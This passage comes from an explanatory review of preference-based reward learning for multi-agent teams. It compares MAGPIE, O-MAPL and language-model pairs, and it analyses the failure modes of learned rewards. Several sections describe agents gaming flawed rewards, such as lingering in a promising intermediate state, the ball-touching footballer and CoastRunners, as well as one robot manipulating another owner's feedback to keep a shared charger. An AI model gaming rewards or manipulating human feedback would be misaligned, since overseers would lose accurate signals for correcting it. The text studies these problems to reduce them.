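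Mu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, maximizing this sum leads to a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. One assumption is that each agent's judge prefers a change in the agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the whole team's return. The supplier's judge would then have to know how much each onion helps the cook, which is the hardest part of credit assignment. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. Their simplest procedure changes one agent's policy at a time and stops when no judge prefers a further change, so in the climbing game it could stop at the payoff of 7, where independent learners often get stuck.

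MAGPIE did about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward in three small coordination games and a simulated mobile-phone production line. In one of the games, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, it learned slightly more slowly and performed slightly worse at the end. MAGPIE took at most about 1 percent longer to train, but using human judges would add much more time. With three agents, each round needs 900 comparisons, which would take 45 to 75 minutes at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, and training includes many rounds.

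MAGPIE also beat two methods that fit a single reward to comparisons of the whole team, but the test favoured MAGPIE. Whenever the agents' judges disagreed, Mu and colleagues gave the other methods a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by a complicated scene. A real person might often notice that one agent's mistake mattered more than another's success. Somebody also had to design the judges' rules. For the production line, this meant deciding how each stage's judge should weigh output, overflowing buffers and energy use, which is much like writing three reward functions.

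### With or without a reward model

O-MAPL leaves the division of credit to the learning algorithm. In the form of reinforcement learning it uses, a complete set of action values implies exactly one reward for each step:

reward = value of the action − γ × expected value of the next state.

If an action is worth 10 and leads to a state worth 9, with γ = 0.99, the reward must have been 10 − 8.91 = 1.09. Bui and colleagues use this difference as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the action values directly to the choices. They decompose the team's value into a weighted sum of the agents' values. The agents then learn to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high value for the team.

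O-MAPL was tested on 19 StarCraft battles and three simulated robots whose joints were controlled by different agents. The StarCraft win rates below are averages over all 19 battles.

| Method | Labels from the quality of the recordings | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred clips | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Fit a reward model, then train on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| O-MAPL with equal weights for all agents | 32.5% | 35.6% |
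| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Fitting a reward model and then training on it was no better on average than imitating the preferred clips. A likely reason is that the reward model's errors carry over into the second stage. Most of O-MAPL's advantage came from skipping the reward model, and a smaller part came from learning how to weight the agents. O-MAPL also had the highest return on all three robots.

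The results for language models are the opposite in three of four tasks. In the table, each pair consists of two small models that work separately. The summary score comes from the formula described earlier, which does not use the original post. The other columns show the percentage of acceptable solutions.

| Model or pair | Summaries | Programs | Tool calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
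| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| One untrained model, about as large as the pair | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 |
| Pair trained on the hand-written reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Pair trained on a reward model | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Pair trained directly on the comparisons | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

Direct training was better only for summaries, and it produced worse travel plans than no training. The two studies differ in their tasks, agents and algorithms, so they don't contradict each other, but they don't show that either approach is generally better. After either kind of preference training, the pairs also did far worse than the single model on tool calls.

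Liu and colleagues collected their comparisons in four rounds so that later rounds included behaviour from partly trained teams. When they instead collected all 80 comparisons before training, the pair with a reward model scored 70.9 on summaries and 7.5 percent on tool calls. The early comparisons contained little teamwork, as in the programming task described earlier.

Examples from stronger models didn't reliably fill this gap. When the pair's summaries were compared with those of models four times as large, the pair scored only 66.5 after training on the reward model. In programming, the pass rate fell to 20.3 percent when the pair's solutions were compared with those of a model that could see both agents' information. The agents may have been unable to produce the solutions the judge preferred.

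Learned rewards also worked better with some training algorithms than others. On summaries, an algorithm with a critic scored 95.2 when trained with the hand-written reward but 23.9 with the reward model. The researchers think the critic learned the reward model's errors and added its own.

The method also used more information than comparisons normally provide. From every 20 pairs, it kept the four whose winners scored highest on the hand-written reward. Judging which of two solutions is better doesn't rank the winners of different pairs, so without the hand-written reward, the method would have needed another score to choose the pairs.

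### Mistaking a means for an end

A person may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that learns from her choice may conclude that she likes the taste of vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much harm this mistake can do.

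The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay for any number of steps or move to the goal, which has a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the waiting state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. If the reward model gives the intermediate state +1 because people like to see the agent get there, the cycle appears to earn 21 / 102 ≈ 0.21 per step. Staying put appears to earn 1 per step, so an agent trained on this reward never goes on to the goal.

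Comparisons can easily produce a much larger error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, meaning how promising that state is. In the standard reward model, the judgement depends only on the rewards in the clip. The researchers prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant if every comparison is between two single moves from the same state and the comparisons connect all the states. In the example, the learned rewards would be 0 for waiting, about 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. Staying in the intermediate state then looks about 50 times as good as completing the cycle. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still keep the agent in the intermediate state.

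The footballer that earned points for touching the ball had the same problem, except that a person had written the error into its reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by rewarding only changes in how promising the state is. A reward model that scores each state separately can't represent such changes, so it rewards agents at every step they spend in a promising state. In a kitchen, people might prefer clips in which the supplier puts an onion on the counter, and the reward model might then give more reward when the counter stays full of onions.

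### Errors in the choices and influence over them

The reward model also depends on an assumption about how often people make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inferred rewards of two clips differ by 4.6 points if people choose one of them 99 percent of the time, and by 6.9 points if they choose it 99.9 percent of the time. A change of less than one percentage point in people's choices therefore widens the gap by 2.3 points.

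Such errors can change an agent's decisions. Suppose an ordinary drive has a return of 0, a successful shortcut 1 and a crash −6. The shortcut is worth taking if the chance of a crash is below about 14 percent. Suppose also that people who compare each outcome with the ordinary drive answer at random 10 percent of the time, and the reward model doesn't account for this. It will infer a return of about 0.89 for the shortcut but only −2.9 for the crash. An agent trained on these returns would take the shortcut even with a 23 percent chance of crashing. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that 10 percent of answers were random. If people were more careful than that, the correction would exaggerate large differences in return instead.

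When several agents learn from human feedback, one agent may also gain by changing the reward function that another learns, as Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*. Suppose two household robots share a charger, and each learns from its own owner's reactions. If the first robot makes a loud noise whenever the second one charges, the second robot's owner may react badly, and the second robot may learn to charge less, leaving the charger free for the first. Collecting comparisons only before training rules out this particular strategy, but it also prevents people from correcting behaviour that appears later.

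### Correcting a written reward

Learning the whole reward from comparisons discards whatever the designer already knew. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, keeps the hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction:

corrected reward = written reward + learned correction.

In the motorway example, the written reward was 16 for blocking the slip road and 14 for letting the car merge. A correction of −3 for each step in which a car is held back would change the scores to 13 and 14. The corrected reward favours merging, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would choose the clip with merging 73 percent of the time. The agent doesn't have to learn from the comparisons that faster traffic is generally better, because the written reward already includes that.

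The method works best when the written reward is wrong in only a few situations, so it selects comparisons that help find them. In tests on environments known for reward hacking, it consistently produced better policies than learning a reward from scratch, with far fewer comparisons. It also did better than other ways of adjusting the written reward. For small environments, its total loss during learning is provably at most a constant factor worse than that of earlier preference methods, even though it starts from a faulty reward.

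M3HF would have kept to the written reward here, as it would have for the boat in CoastRunners. Repair lets people's preferences overrule that reward, so mistaken preferences can damage a reward that was right. Comparisons of a whole team can show that the team's reward was too high without showing which agent's share to reduce.
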